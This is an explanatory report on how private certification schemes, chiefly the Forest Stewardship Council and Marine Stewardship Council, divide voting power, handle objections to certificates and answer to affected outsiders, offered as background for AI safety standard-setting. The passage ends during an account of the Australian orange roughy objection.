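# Public accountability of private standard-setting bodies for AI safety

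## What are private standard-setting bodies, and why should they answer to the public?

A private standard-setting body is an organisation outside government that writes rules for others to follow. In the United States, such bodies write safety rules for microwave ovens and gas pipelines, and state governments rely on the standards of private medical associations to decide which surgeons may operate. The Brookings book chapter *What Is Private Governance?* gives an estimate of more than 100,000 US standards in 2014, over half of them from the private sector. It counts rules as private governance if they carry authority, affect people beyond the group's own members, and have a substantial impact.

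Private bodies now also write safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI). Most people an unsafe AI system would put at risk are not members of those bodies.

Private bodies have set rules of this kind for forestry since 1993 and for fisheries since the late 1990s, so their methods of answering to outsiders now have a track record.

### One plank, four roles

An oak plank in a hardware shop might carry the label of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). The arrangements behind that label involve four kinds of organisation.

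FSC is the scheme owner, which means it writes the standard and owns the label. FSC's *Certification system* explains that FSC does not inspect forests or issue certificates itself. A certifier, which is an auditing firm, visits the forest where the oak grew, checks it against FSC's standard and decides whether to issue a certificate. If it does, the company that manages the forest becomes a certificate holder and signs a trademark licence agreement with FSC for the right to use the label. The sawmill that cut the plank also needs a certificate for chain of custody, meaning the records and checks that link a labelled product to its certified source through every change of ownership.

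An accreditation body approves certifiers and checks their work. For FSC, this is Assurance Services International (ASI). Its staff assess each certifier every year, partly in the office, partly remotely and partly in the field.

ASI can sanction certifiers but not the companies they certify. If an ASI assessor visits the oak forest and finds felling where the standard forbids it, ASI cannot suspend the forest company's certificate or even order the company to correct the fault. It reports the problem to the certifier, which must weigh the evidence and may dispute ASI's reading or ask FSC to clarify the rule. If the certifier does its job badly, ASI can suspend it. The certifier can suspend or end the forest company's certificate, and FSC can block the company from the system.

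The forest company pays the certifier that judges it, which is an obvious conflict of interest. FSC has no say in the size of that fee, though certifiers must publish their general fee schedules. FSC pays ASI for its services and says it gives ASI no other funding. A family living beside the forest has no contract with any of these organisations, although it can use FSC's complaints procedure.

### How the schemes began

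FSC originated with the Woodworkers' Alliance for Rain Forest Protection, a group of small North American furniture workshops that became concerned in the late 1980s about what their use of exotic hardwood was doing to tropical forests. By 1990, according to Meidinger (1999), in *"Private" Environmental Regulation, Human Rights, and Community*, they had concluded that environmentalists should set up a certification system for tropical timber as soon as possible. Somebody had already proposed a similar idea to the International Tropical Timber Organization, an intergovernmental body, but some of its members suspected a disguised boycott of tropical timber and others thought the idea unworkable. Environmental groups gave up on that route. The World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF) and the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, put significant resources behind a private scheme, and its backers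 founded FSC in Toronto in 1993.

The year before, governments at the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro had failed to agree on binding commitments for forests. Du's *Clearing the fog* describes FSC as a follow-up to that conference. According to Meidinger's dates, the plan for FSC predated this failure, though the failure probably helped it win support.

FSC's founders excluded governments from membership, but FSC accepted government money on condition that it carried no restrictions that would affect FSC's independence. By 1999 this was a considerable amount, mostly from Europe. In the late 1990s the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) began doing the same work for wild-caught fish. *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative* (Dingwerth 2017) describes this as a copy of FSC's approach. MSC has the same four roles, with ASI again as the accreditation body, but it calls its certifiers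 conformity assessment bodies.

### Why companies join

The forest company seeks a certificate because of pressure from customers, not because a law requires it. Du notes that forest products need no FSC label to enter the market of any World Trade Organization member. But leading firms in a supply chain increasingly require their suppliers to comply with a private standard, because this helps them manage those suppliers and protects their own reputation. If the hardware chain will stock only labelled oak, the sawmill must find certified logs, and the forest company has a reason to call in an auditor.

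The political scientist Benjamin Cashore gave this arrangement its academic name, "non-state market-driven" governance. Cashore (2002), in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*, wrote of schemes that bypass the traditional authority of the state and use the supply chain to create incentives and force companies to comply. A later article, Levin, Cashore and Koppell (2009), in *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*, lists the features that set such schemes apart:

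- The state does not use its sovereign authority to require anyone to follow the rules.
- The scheme has standing procedures for including a wide range of interested parties and for adapting over time.
- The rules deal with social and environmental problems.
- Support comes from producers and consumers along the supply chain, who weigh the costs and benefits of joining.
- Somebody verifies compliance.

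The last feature separates the oak plank from one that carries only the seller's promise.

"Voluntary" and Cashore's word "force" are both accurate, though they seem to conflict. The forest company can legally ignore FSC, but whether it can do so in practice depends on how many of its buyers insist on the label.

Few companies joined certification schemes in the early years. *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007), as summarised by Levin and colleagues, describes how such schemes grow. The first companies to join are early movers, firms that campaigners have shamed or boycotted, and firms that already meet most of the standard. The remaining companies face higher costs. Without a price premium or strong demand, they stay away until the scheme owner relaxes its rules, and if it refuses, their trade association may write a rival standard. Something similar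 happened in forestry, where the American Forest and Paper Association set up its own programme with competing standards. A scheme has no authority without certificate holders, so companies have leverage over its owner even before any vote, while a family living beside the forest has none of this leverage.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever receives the account, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" often means little more than open or well-behaved, and one can check whether it applies.

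The oak forest's certifier is accountable to ASI in this sense. It must give ASI information about its audits, and ASI can question and judge those audits and suspend the certifier if it finds them inadequate.

The family beside the forest can read what the auditor wrote, because FSC makes all forest management audit reports public, but reading a report doesn't oblige anyone to answer the family's questions. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability but not enough by itself, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. He says much the same of consultation. If FSC invites comments on a draft standard, the family has a chance to influence the rule in advance, but FSC has not yet had to justify anything it did.

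Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. Consequences can include fines, bad publicity or a veto. They may also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. A consequence must be possible, even if nobody ever imposes it.

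Only some voting rights count as accountability under Bovens's definition. FSC's members hold directors to account when they elect the board, because they can judge the directors' past conduct and replace them. Voting on a standard only lets members take part in making policy. Such participation has its own value, but a scheme can offer plenty of it and still give outsiders no way to hold its leaders to account afterwards.

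### Answering to whom?

Bovens's definition doesn't specify who the forum should be. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe two answers: a delegation model, in which power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, and a participation model, in which they answer to those their actions affect.

Grant and Keohane use the World Bank to show how much the two kinds of accountability can differ. Delegated accountability is strong at the Bank because governments created it, fund it and control its board. A senior official who severely antagonises the United States government has to resign, and they cite Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the Bank, as an example. The poor people affected by the Bank's policies have no comparable power. Campaign groups and Bank officials therefore accuse each other of being unaccountable,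 and each side is right under one kind of accountability. The campaign groups complain that the Bank answers to nobody who suffers from its decisions. Bank officials, who answer to their superiors and to member states, complain that the campaign groups answer to nobody.

In a democratic election the two models coincide, because the voters who hand over power also live under the results. Private schemes have no such electorate. Grant and Keohane point out that companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) came into being without authorisation from any group even remotely representative of the world's population. Dingwerth calls such private regulators "self-mandated". He argues that FSC, a new kind of body without a mandate, had to justify itself, and did so partly by making itself look like an international institution, with membership categories, a general assembly and founding principles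 written like a legal document. He finds that later schemes relied less on democratic credentials, partly because private regulation had become familiar by then. If he is right, a new scheme owner today will feel less pressure to give outsiders a say than FSC did in 1993.

Grant and Keohane themselves raise a serious difficulty with the participation model. If being affected were enough to earn a seat, every buyer of petrol could claim one at OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They conclude that no global public exists that could hold power-holders to account as a national electorate does, and they suggest more modest substitutes, such as a right to comment on draft rules or a definition of "affected" that covers only people in a particular region. Deciding who counts as affected is fairly easy for the oak forest, where it can mean those who live and work there, but much harder for a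 harm that spreads across the world.

### How a scheme can please its members and fail the public

Du's figures give a sense of how small FSC's membership is relative to the reach of its standards. In December 2018 FSC had 1,087 members, including both organisations and individuals. Forests certified to its standards covered more than 200 million hectares in 85 countries, roughly 14 per cent of the world's managed forest.

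Suppose the members of a scheme agree that timber companies may log steep slopes if they leave some old forest elsewhere untouched. The retailers get a steady supply, and the conservation groups get a reserve they had wanted for years. But the logging washes mud into the drinking water of a village below. On the delegation model, nothing has gone wrong, because the scheme's leaders did what the members asked and can defend it at the next general assembly.

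Some members, such as NGOs, may claim to speak for the village, and often they will do it well. But Grant and Keohane observe that few NGOs have clear procedures for answering to anyone except their donors and their own members. NGOs can also be wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dump the Brent Spar, an oil installation, at sea, and later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the oil on board.

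Before the financial crisis of 2007, the three largest credit-rating agencies gave their safest ratings to bundles of very risky mortgages. According to the Brookings chapter, the companies that issued these securities paid for the ratings and shopped among the agencies for the best one. The agencies and their clients, the issuers, made money, while investors and the public bore the losses.

Defenders of private schemes reasonably reply that a voluntary label that saves some forest is better than no label, and that nobody has to buy the labelled wood. Dingwerth takes this argument seriously but doubts that it can justify a scheme on its own, because the actual benefit is often unknown or modest. Private schemes can also weaken public regulation. Meidinger expected that where certification seemed to work, governments might move their own regulators to other tasks. *Human Rights Due Diligence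 and Evolution of Voluntary Sustainability Standards* (Partiti, 2023) describes how private schemes can delay or hinder binding public rules. A private inspector with no duty to the village could then replace a public one whom it could reach through its elected representatives. The case for public duties is therefore strongest where a scheme has real influence, since a label that few buyers ask for displaces very little public regulation.

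Unhappy members can at least leave, which can hurt the standard-setting body. Greenpeace International, a founding member of FSC, left in 2018 in a dispute over the "FSC Mix" certificate, as Partiti recounts. Consumers can stop buying certified products. Grant and Keohane count such pressure from markets, peers and public opinion as accountability, but they add that people need power of their own to hold the powerful to account. The village is neither a member nor a customer, and it depends on others to notice the mud.

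### Five tests

The definition and the two models together yield five questions to put to any private scheme, in forestry, fisheries or AI.

- Who has a vote, both on the standard and on who runs the body? FSC divides its members' votes among economic, social and environmental chambers, but people outside the membership have none.
- Who can challenge a decision? A right to complain is worth more if it extends to non-members and if someone independent has to give a reasoned answer.
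- What does the body publish? Outsiders need the audit findings and the reasons for a decision, in time to act on them.
- Who can impose a penalty, and on whom? ASI can suspend the certifier of the oak forest, for example, but not the forest company.
- Who pays? A certifier that depends on the forest company's fee has a reason to keep that company content, and the family next door pays it nothing.

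## Who votes on the rules in forestry and fisheries certification?

FSC's members vote on its policies and elect its board. MSC has no voting members, and its board of trustees decides on the standard after taking advice.

### How FSC divides the votes

FSC's highest authority is its General Assembly, a meeting of all members held at least once every three years. Under FSC's *Statuts* (2025), the French text of its governing rules, each member belongs to one of three chambers, and each chamber has a third of the votes. The economic chamber includes timber companies, retailers, consultants and certifiers. Trade unions and development charities join the social chamber, and conservation groups join the environmental one. An Indigenous organisation can belong to any of the three, depending on its main purpose.

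Every chamber has a northern half and a southern half with equal weight. "North" and "South" stand roughly for richer and poorer countries, and the board classifies countries using international criteria such as the World Bank's. Within each half, FSC gives organisations 90 per cent of the votes and individuals 10 per cent. Because these shares are fixed, FSC can admit any number of timber companies without letting them outvote everyone else.

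Each of the six half-chambers therefore has 16.7 per cent of FSC's total votes, with 15 per cent held by organisations and 1.7 per cent by individuals. Suppose the southern half of the social chamber has 50 organisations and 100 individuals, and all of them vote. Each organisation then has 0.3 per cent of the total and each individual about 0.017 per cent, so an organisation's vote counts 18 times as much as an individual's. If the same half had only 20 organisations, each would have 0.75 per cent. Because a member's vote counts for more in a smaller group, it matters who decides which group a member belongs to.

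The family living beside the oak forest could apply to join. It would need letters of support from two existing members, preferably including at least one from the chamber it wanted to enter. The board would examine the application, and other members could contest it. If the family joined as individuals, its share of the vote would be tiny, so it would do better to form a community organisation with its neighbours.

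### What a motion needs to pass

A motion is a proposal to create or change an FSC statute or policy. FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* gives three conditions for passing one:

- Members with more than half the voting power in each chamber must take part. This is the quorum, and abstentions count towards it.
- More than half of the votes in every chamber must be in favour.
- Two thirds of all votes must be in favour.

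Abstentions drop out of the last two calculations. Because the chambers have equal weight, the overall result is the average of the three chamber results:

| Economic chamber | Social chamber | Environmental chamber | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 100% | 100% | 83% | Fails, no majority in the economic chamber |
| 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% | Fails, below two thirds |
| 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | Fails, below two thirds |
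| 60% | 70% | 70% | 66.7% | Passes |
| 51% | 51% | 98% | 66.7% | Passes |

FSC says a motion that meets these conditions has consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition. The chamber majority rule protects each interest from the other two, which could otherwise pass a motion alone because two unanimous chambers have exactly two thirds of the votes. The overall majority rule stops narrow majorities from changing the system, even when all three chambers lean the same way.

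### How few votes can block a motion

Half the votes in one chamber, or a sixth of all votes, can block a motion, because the remaining half is not a majority. Northern and southern members each hold half of a chamber's votes, so if the northern members of the economic chamber all vote no, they can defeat a motion that every other FSC member supports. Any of the other five northern or southern groups can do the same.

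The blocking share can be smaller if some members don't vote. Under its statutes, FSC calculates voting weight from the votes cast, and each chamber keeps its third of the total whatever its turnout. If turnout in a chamber is just above half, half of those voters can block a motion, though they hold only about a quarter of the chamber's full weight, or 8.3 per cent of FSC's.

In an extreme case, members with far less of the vote than this could block a motion. The statutes don't specify how low turnout affects the northern and southern halves, but the natural reading is that each half also keeps its weight. Suppose all the northern members of a chamber vote but only a tenth of the southern ones do. Turnout is 55 per cent, which meets the quorum. The few southern voters then hold half the chamber's vote and can block the motion, although they would hold only 1.7 per cent of FSC's total vote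 if everyone voted.

A chamber can't block a motion by staying away. If the assembly misses its quorum, FSC sends the question to a postal or electronic ballot within two months. That ballot needs no quorum, though the majority rules still apply, so a few voters could decide for a chamber that makes up a third of the organisation.

Proxy voting makes low turnout less likely. One member can cast votes for up to five organisations and any number of individuals, from any chamber. A union that can't send anyone to the meeting can still vote if it finds a member it trusts to act as its proxy.

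### Who decides what comes to a vote

Only members can propose motions, and each proposer needs a seconder from each of the other two chambers. According to FSC's *Motions 2025*, members submitted 49 motions for the 2025 assembly, and a committee acting for the board accepted 48. Proposers later withdrew or merged some of them.

Motions that the assembly doesn't reach lapse, so their order matters. Under FSC's rules of procedure for 2025, motions to change the statutes came first. A survey of members set the order of the rest, with every member's answer counted equally instead of weighted by chamber. The chamber with the most respondents therefore had the most influence over which policy motions came up early. FSC defends this by saying that the weights are for deciding motions, not ranking them, but a low-ranked motion might never be decided.

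A proposer had three minutes to introduce a motion, and other speakers had two minutes each. To change a motion's text during the week, the proposer needed signatures from ten members in each chamber who were attending in person, by ten o'clock on the Monday night. The original rules let each chamber choose only one motion to be changed this way. After several members objected, the board proposed raising the limit to two per chamber in FSC's *Modificaciones a la Sección 5.3 del Reglamento Interno de la Asamblea General* (2025). A large organisation with several delegates could collect the thirty signatures in a day or two, but a village association taking part by video link would have found it much harder.

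Non-members could attend as observers but could not speak or vote.

Once members pass a motion, neither the board nor FSC's staff can change it. The board must carry it out within a reasonable time and report its progress. Members also elect the twelve directors, two from each half of each chamber, and can remove them, so this vote counts as accountability in Bovens's sense.

### The 2025 General Assembly in Panama

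FSC held its tenth General Assembly in Panama City from 26 to 31 October 2025, with more than 700 people attending. FSC lists 16 motions that passed. Some call for simpler rules, easier certification of Indigenous forests and a digital system to control volumes of certified material. Another requires FSC to certify forest restoration.

Motion 45 dealt with intact forest landscapes, large areas of forest with little sign of human disturbance. FSC's members had argued for nearly a decade about how much of these areas to keep free of logging. Joeri Zwerts, a professor at Utrecht University and an individual member, drafted a motion to replace fixed thresholds of protection with rules based on conservation outcomes. He then negotiated the text for months with environmental groups, Indigenous representatives, scientists and companies. Interholco's *FSC General Assembly adopts motion to update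 Intact Forest Landscape conservation* (2025) reports that it passed with broad support. Interholco, a timber company managing 1.16 million hectares of forest in the Republic of Congo, had a direct interest in the result. Still, the episode shows how well the chamber rule can work. Zwerts had almost no voting weight, but he changed a central policy by persuading all three interests, whose agreement he needed.

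Other motions failed because one chamber rejected them. ATIBT (2025), an international association for tropical timber, proposed one motion on the expertise and oversight of auditors and another on managing whole landscapes. By ATIBT's account, the economic chamber rejected both, despite strong support in the other two. This matches the first row of the table, though ATIBT gives no percentages. It also slightly weakens the idea that businesses share a single interest, since ATIBT represents tropical producers and FSC places trade associations in the economic chamber.

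Certifiers vote in that chamber too, including on motions about auditors. The statutes bar certifiers from the board and tell members to abstain when their interests conflict with FSC's. Without a breakdown of the vote, outsiders can't tell whether certifiers affected the result.

One copy of FSC's report on the assembly gives the number of motions members voted on as 36, and another gives it as 42. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists 42 motions in all, with a separate category for those "not voted on". Most likely, 42 motions reached the assembly, members voted on 36, and the other six lapsed. Interholco reports that 34 were debated and 15 approved. By FSC's figures, members passed 16 motions, fewer than half on either count.

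### The motions to change the votes themselves

Motion 01 would have adjusted the voting percentages of individuals and organisations, and Motion 05 would have added a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples. Neither is on FSC's list of passed motions, and the statutes as amended in October 2025 still have three chambers and a 10 per cent voting cap for individuals.

Members probably rejected both motions. Interholco reports that they were "not approved" because members thought motion 01 was too large a change to make without wider consultation and worried that motion 05 would make the system too complex, although many expressed strong support for Indigenous rights. The proposers probably didn't withdraw the motions before the assembly, because both are on FSC's list of 42, which omits two that were withdrawn earlier. The assembly probably didn't run out of time for them either, because both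 would have required changes to the statutes, and FSC took such motions first. But Interholco gives no vote figures, and FSC shows the full details of motions only to members.

FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) would have allowed supporters of Motion 05 to resubmit it during the week of the assembly, when the rules barred all other new motions. The exception needed the members' approval. The proposal suggests that supporters were still looking for an acceptable version of the motion when the assembly began.

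The worry about complexity has some basis. If four chambers each held a quarter of the votes, the share needed to block a motion would fall from 16.7 to 12.5 per cent, a fourth group would gain a veto, and each existing chamber would lose a quarter of its weight. But Indigenous peoples hold legal or customary rights over much of the forest that FSC certifies, which makes them more than one interest group among many. Their organisations are now spread over three chambers and can't be sure of a majority in any of them. FSC's standing Indigenous committee advises the board but has no vote in the assembly.

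Members did pass motion 03, on the criteria for assigning new members to chambers. The amended statutes require the board to write a protocol that considers an applicant's support for FSC's mission, its interest and experience in the chamber's field, and its commitment to the chamber's work. The voting system depends on these criteria. A university researcher, for example, can belong to any chamber, depending on whether the research is mainly about timber markets, workers or wildlife. If enough people with commercial ties joined the social chamber, its third of the votes would no longer protect the people it is meant for.

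### MSC's trustees and advisers

MSC copied FSC's separation of roles but not its voting. It is a charity registered in England, and its Board of Trustees has the final say on its standards and strategy. The trustees choose new trustees. Board members come from fields such as the seafood trade, marine science and conservation, but no group of fishers or campaigners can elect or dismiss them.

Two bodies advise the board, but neither can pass or veto a standard. The Technical Advisory Board, made up largely of scientists and other specialists, advises on the content of the standards and how certifiers should apply them. The Stakeholder Advisory Council brings in views from industry, conservation groups and others with an interest in fishing. The chairs of both bodies also sit on the board, so outside views can reach the trustees when they make decisions.

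The present council replaced a larger Stakeholder Council, which had one group of members for public interests, such as conservation and science, and another for commercial interests. The older council looked more like FSC's chamber system, but it too could only advise. The smaller council is easier to convene, and outsiders lost no binding vote in the change because they had never had one.

A fishing village harmed by a certified fleet can therefore write to MSC during a public consultation or hope that someone on the advisory council takes up its case, but it can't join MSC and vote. When an FSC member's proposal fails, the member at least knows which chamber rejected it, while an MSC adviser has to rely on the trustees to explain why.

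There are still good arguments for MSC's design. How many fish a stock can lose each year and still recover is partly a scientific question, so it makes little sense for interest groups to settle it by bargaining. MSC's trustees can also act in cases where a veto would have stopped FSC. They have a legal duty to serve the charity's purpose, which the Charity Commission for England and Wales can enforce. That duty gives some protection against fraud or mismanagement, but the Commission doesn't decide how many sharks a good fishery may catch by accident.

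### What the ISEAL code requires

FSC and MSC belong to the ISEAL Alliance, an association of sustainability schemes that sets rules for how its members write standards. ISEAL's *Standard-Setting Code* (2014) required scheme owners to identify the groups with an interest in a standard, seek a balance among those taking part, and make a particular effort to reach disadvantaged groups. Scheme owners had to hold a public consultation of at least 60 days on a new standard, normally followed by a second round, and publish how they had dealt with the comments.

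The code also required scheme owners to aim for consensus. If they had to vote instead, no single interest group was to dominate the decision. ISEAL has since incorporated these rules into a wider *Code of Good Practice* (2023), which keeps the principle of balanced participation.

The code does not require chambers, an election, or a vote for the people affected. A board of trustees with a mixed membership can comply if it consults widely, which is why two such different systems can belong to the same association. The code sets minimum requirements for participation but does less for accountability as Bovens defines it.

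### Do balanced votes produce balanced power?

In *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, Moog, Spicer and Böhm (2015) used FSC to test whether schemes in which companies and campaigners both have seats can regulate an industry. They accept that FSC got different groups to write forestry standards together, but think it failed to transform commercial forestry or stop tropical deforestation. They blame market forces and the gap in resources between companies and NGOs.

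Even with equal votes, large companies have an advantage over small charities. A large company can pay someone to follow every consultation for years, while a small charity may have to choose between attending a standards meeting and doing its work in the forest. Companies can also threaten to move to a rival label.

FSC's defenders can point out that the veto protects every chamber. The environmental chamber can stop timber companies from weakening a rule, however few members or little money it has. Campaigners have less protection than that in a scheme run by a trade association. But a veto also preserves whatever rules already exist, which helps campaigners when the standard is strong and companies when it is weak. On the two ATIBT motions, two chambers wanted a change and the third, content with the existing rules, blocked it.

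Campaigners also dislike some results that no chamber vetoed. At the previous assembly, in Bali in 2022, FSC's board proposed motion 37, which would allow certification of some timber plantations that had replaced natural forest between 1994 and 2020. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* says the pulp and paper industry had wanted this for years, and reports that many of these forests were illegally cleared, with abuses of Indigenous people in Malaysia and Indonesia. Earthsight is a campaigning organisation that investigates environmental crime, and its headline blames industry for blocking other reforms in Bali. But it also reports that motion 37 won large majorities in all three chambers, and that many environmental groups were keener on it than some companies.

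Supporters of the change argued that a permanent ban gave companies no reason to repair the damage, and FSC now requires such companies to remedy past harm before they can qualify. The new rule may be sensible, but people who had lost land to plantations got no separate vote on it, and a large majority of FSC's members can't consent on their behalf. Their lack of a separate vote is a stronger argument for an Indigenous chamber than any complaint about industry vetoes.

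Greenpeace International's departure in 2018 exposed a different weakness. When a member leaves, its chamber still has a third of the votes, and the remaining members get larger shares. If the most critical conservation groups all left, the environmental chamber would keep its formal voting power, but a majority within it might become much easier to win. Moog and colleagues had warned three years earlier that NGOs could leave and that the scheme would lose some legitimacy if they did. Another reading is that Greenpeace gave up a vote it could have used. Other environmental groups, including WWF, stayed and took part in Panama, and the chamber still can't approve anything unless enough of them agree.

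Dingwerth's *North-South Parity in Global Governance* (2008) takes the equal split of votes between North and South more seriously than most institutional gestures of this kind, but the split did not give southern members equal influence in practice. Members from poorer countries often have less money and fewer staff for the long negotiations before a vote. FSC's official languages are English, Spanish and French, and a motion to add Portuguese, the language of Brazil, is not on the list of motions that passed in 2025.

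FSC has tried to reduce these costs. Its fees vary between North and South, and members who can't afford to attend an assembly can ask for help, with priority for southern members if funds are available. The 2025 assembly also let people speak and vote online. These measures help southern members take part, but don't ensure that they represent the people most at risk. For example, a pulp company based in São Paulo would normally sit in the southern half of the economic chamber, since the board can consider where an organisation is registered when it is unclear which half it belongs to. The company would be as entitled to that seat as any other member, but its interests may be opposed to those of a village beside its plantation.

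MSC avoids some of these criticisms only because it promises less. It has no southern half that could misrepresent anyone, and no chamber that an industry could use as a veto. Critics of its standard have mostly had to work from outside. From 2018, Make Stewardship Count, a coalition of conservation groups and scientists, campaigned for tighter rules on accidental catch and shark finning. The trustees approved a revised fisheries standard in 2022 after a long review with public consultations, but it would be hard to show how much of the revision was due to the campaign. Under FSC's system, the same groups could have put a motion on the agenda and forced a recorded decision, although half of one chamber could have voted the motion down.

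## How can an outsider challenge a certificate?

People with no vote on a standard can still dispute how a certifier applied it. The Marine Stewardship Council lets those who took part in a fishery's assessment object before the certifier makes its final decision. The Forest Stewardship Council relies on complaints, which usually concern a company that already has a certificate.

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations agency responsible for fisheries, adopted voluntary guidelines for fish labels in 2005 and revised them in 2009. The guidelines call for written procedures for complaints and appeals, and for someone impartial to hear them. MSC has had an objections procedure since 2001 and says it has revised it several times, partly to comply with the FAO guidelines.

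### Who may object to a fishery

A village that shares its fishing grounds with a fleet seeking an MSC certificate can object to the result only if it joined the assessment early, as MSC's *Engage with a fishery assessment* explains. The certifier first publishes a draft report with provisional scores. Anyone can comment on it within 60 days, or within 30 if the fishery is renewing a certificate. The certifier's team then visits the site, and the villagers can speak to the team in person or online during the visit. The village becomes a registered stakeholder if it comments on the draft or takes part in the visit. Otherwise, it can't comment on later drafts or object to the result.

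After the visit, independent scientists review the certifier's revised scores, and registered stakeholders have 30 days to comment on the next version. The certifier then publishes a Final Draft Report with its decision on whether the fishery should pass. The village has 15 working days to send MSC a Notice of Objection, in English and on MSC's template. This is a short time to answer a long technical report, though the villagers will have seen earlier drafts. MSC says a longer limit would unfairly delay the fishery's certificate.

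The fishery's client (the company or group that asked for the assessment) can also object, as can anyone left out because of the certifier's mistake, such as a group it should have notified. A village that never heard about the assessment has no right to object unless the certifier broke the rules on informing people.

### What an objection must show

The scoring system determines what an objector can achieve. In MSC's description of the procedure before 2025, a fishery gets a score on each of 28 performance indicators, grouped under three principles: the health of the stock, the effect on the environment and the quality of management. It fails if it scores below 60 on any indicator or averages below 80 on any principle. A score between 60 and 80 on an indicator brings a condition that the fishery raise that score to 80 within five years.

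A single indicator can decide the result. An adjudicator upheld an objection about the management of the Faroese mackerel fishery, where the coastal states had not agreed how to divide the catch. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) says that the certifier, Det Norske Veritas, then rescored the indicator below 60, and the fishery left the programme.

An objection can have several elements, and MSC applies three tests to each:

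- It must rely on information that the certifier received during the assessment, unless the certifier's mistake kept the objector out.
- It must concern the assessment process or the certifier's performance, including the reasons the certifier gave for its scores.
- If proven, it must make a material difference to the outcome, for example by adding a condition or changing a pass to a fail.

The objection goes ahead if at least one element passes all three tests. The villagers may well have a valid objection if they sent in catch records on time and the certifier ignored them, but not if they argue that MSC should never certify trawlers.

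### From objection to ruling

MSC began using version 2.0 of its objections process on 27 February 2025 and has since moved to version 2.1. Under version 2.0, an independent adjudicator with legal expertise in resolving disputes decides whether the objector is eligible. ASI, which also oversees the certifiers, then appraises each element against the three tests and decides how to deal with it.

ASI itself usually investigates the objection. It reads the assessment documents, consults the parties and publishes a report listing any breaches of the rules. The certifier must respond, and correct its own report if necessary, before making a final decision on the certificate.

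ASI can also refer an objection to the adjudicator, who encourages the objector and the certifier to settle. The certifier has to reply in detail and say whether it will change its report, and the adjudicator then arranges another consultation. If the two sides still disagree, the adjudicator holds a hearing and can uphold the objection, dismiss it or send the report back to the certifier for changes. A panel of up to three adjudicators can hear a complex case or several objections together.

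MSC provides administrative support but takes no part in the decision.

### What the 2025 pilot changed

Before 2025 the adjudicator handled an objection from start to finish, judging whether it had a reasonable chance of success, encouraging the parties to talk and holding a hearing if they couldn't agree. The MSC then introduced ASI's investigations as a 12-month pilot and reserved adjudication for exceptional cases (MSC, 2025).

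MSC expected the new process to take two to three months, compared with up to nine under the old one. It also expected lower costs, because parties had often felt obliged to hire lawyers and had to travel to hearings. A working group with members from NGOs and the fishing industry had reviewed the old procedure and proposed improvements.

Objectors now find it much harder to get a hearing before someone outside the certification system. ASI supervises the certifiers year-round, so if it finds that one made a serious error, people may ask why ASI's own checks didn't prevent it. This gives ASI some reason to clear the certifier.

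MSC defends the pilot by saying that ASI analysed 50 earlier objections and reached the same result as the adjudicators in over 95 per cent of them. This is some evidence that ASI can do the job, but ASI was testing itself. If the adjudicators had rejected most of the objections in that sample, a reviewer who rejected all of them would also have scored well. It would be more useful to know how often ASI agreed with the adjudicators in the cases that objectors won.

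MSC said it would review the pilot after 12 months. On 27 February 2026, exactly a year after the pilot began, it issued version 2.1 of the process and an extension of the pilot. MSC's *Supporting documents* lists both but no review of the first year, and MSC doesn't appear to have published one.

### What it costs

An objector has to pay MSC a fee once the objection is accepted for appraisal. The objection form gives the amount, and MSC can waive it in exceptional circumstances. In August 2010, MSC's trustees decided to cut the maximum fee from £15,000 to £5,000 (FiskerForum, *MSC reduces costs in Objection Procedure*, 2010). Chris Ninnes, then MSC's deputy chief executive, said the lower cap made inability to pay less likely to deter anyone from objecting (SeafoodSource, *MSC reduces cost cap on objections*).

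WWF can easily afford the £5,000 fee, but a village association might not have that much to spend in a year. An objector also needs someone to read hundreds of pages, find the weak points in the scoring and explain them in technical English. The village has to find its own experts to challenge the certifier's team, which the fishery pays for.

### Two cases from 2020 and 2021

In August 2018 Usufuku Honten, a Japanese company, entered its East Atlantic bluefin tuna fishery for assessment. No bluefin fishery had held an MSC certificate before. The certifier, Control Union Pesca, proposed to certify the fishery, and WWF and The Pew Charitable Trusts objected. Eldon Greenberg, an environmental lawyer and mediator, held a hearing on 1 and 2 June 2020.

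MSC's *Assessors must reconsider important evidence* (2020) reports that Greenberg upheld one of the four objections, which concerned the evidence on how long bluefin take to grow and reproduce. If a certifier assumes that the fish mature faster than they do, it will expect the stock to rebuild sooner and may give the fishery too high a score. Greenberg gave Control Union Pesca until 17 July to respond, after which WWF and the fishery had five days to comment. The certifier kept its recommendation, and the fishery got its certificate in August 2020, although WWF still opposed it.

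The objectors won on a point that matters for the stock's recovery, but two years of assessment still ended in the result they had tried to prevent. An upheld objection requires the certifier to address a fault in its reasoning, which it can sometimes do by giving a better explanation.

The objection to the Australian orange roughy fishery was different because it rested on the species' legal status, which a certifier can't change by adding evidence on growth rates. The fishery entered assessment in October 2019, and the adjudicator held a hearing in November 2020. MSC's *Independent adjudicator issues decision on objections to Australian orange roughy* (2021) reports that the adjudicator upheld one objection because Australian law classes the species as "conservation dependent". The certifier, MRAG Americas, had until 19 February 2021 to respond, and certification was still undecided when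 MSC announced the ruling.

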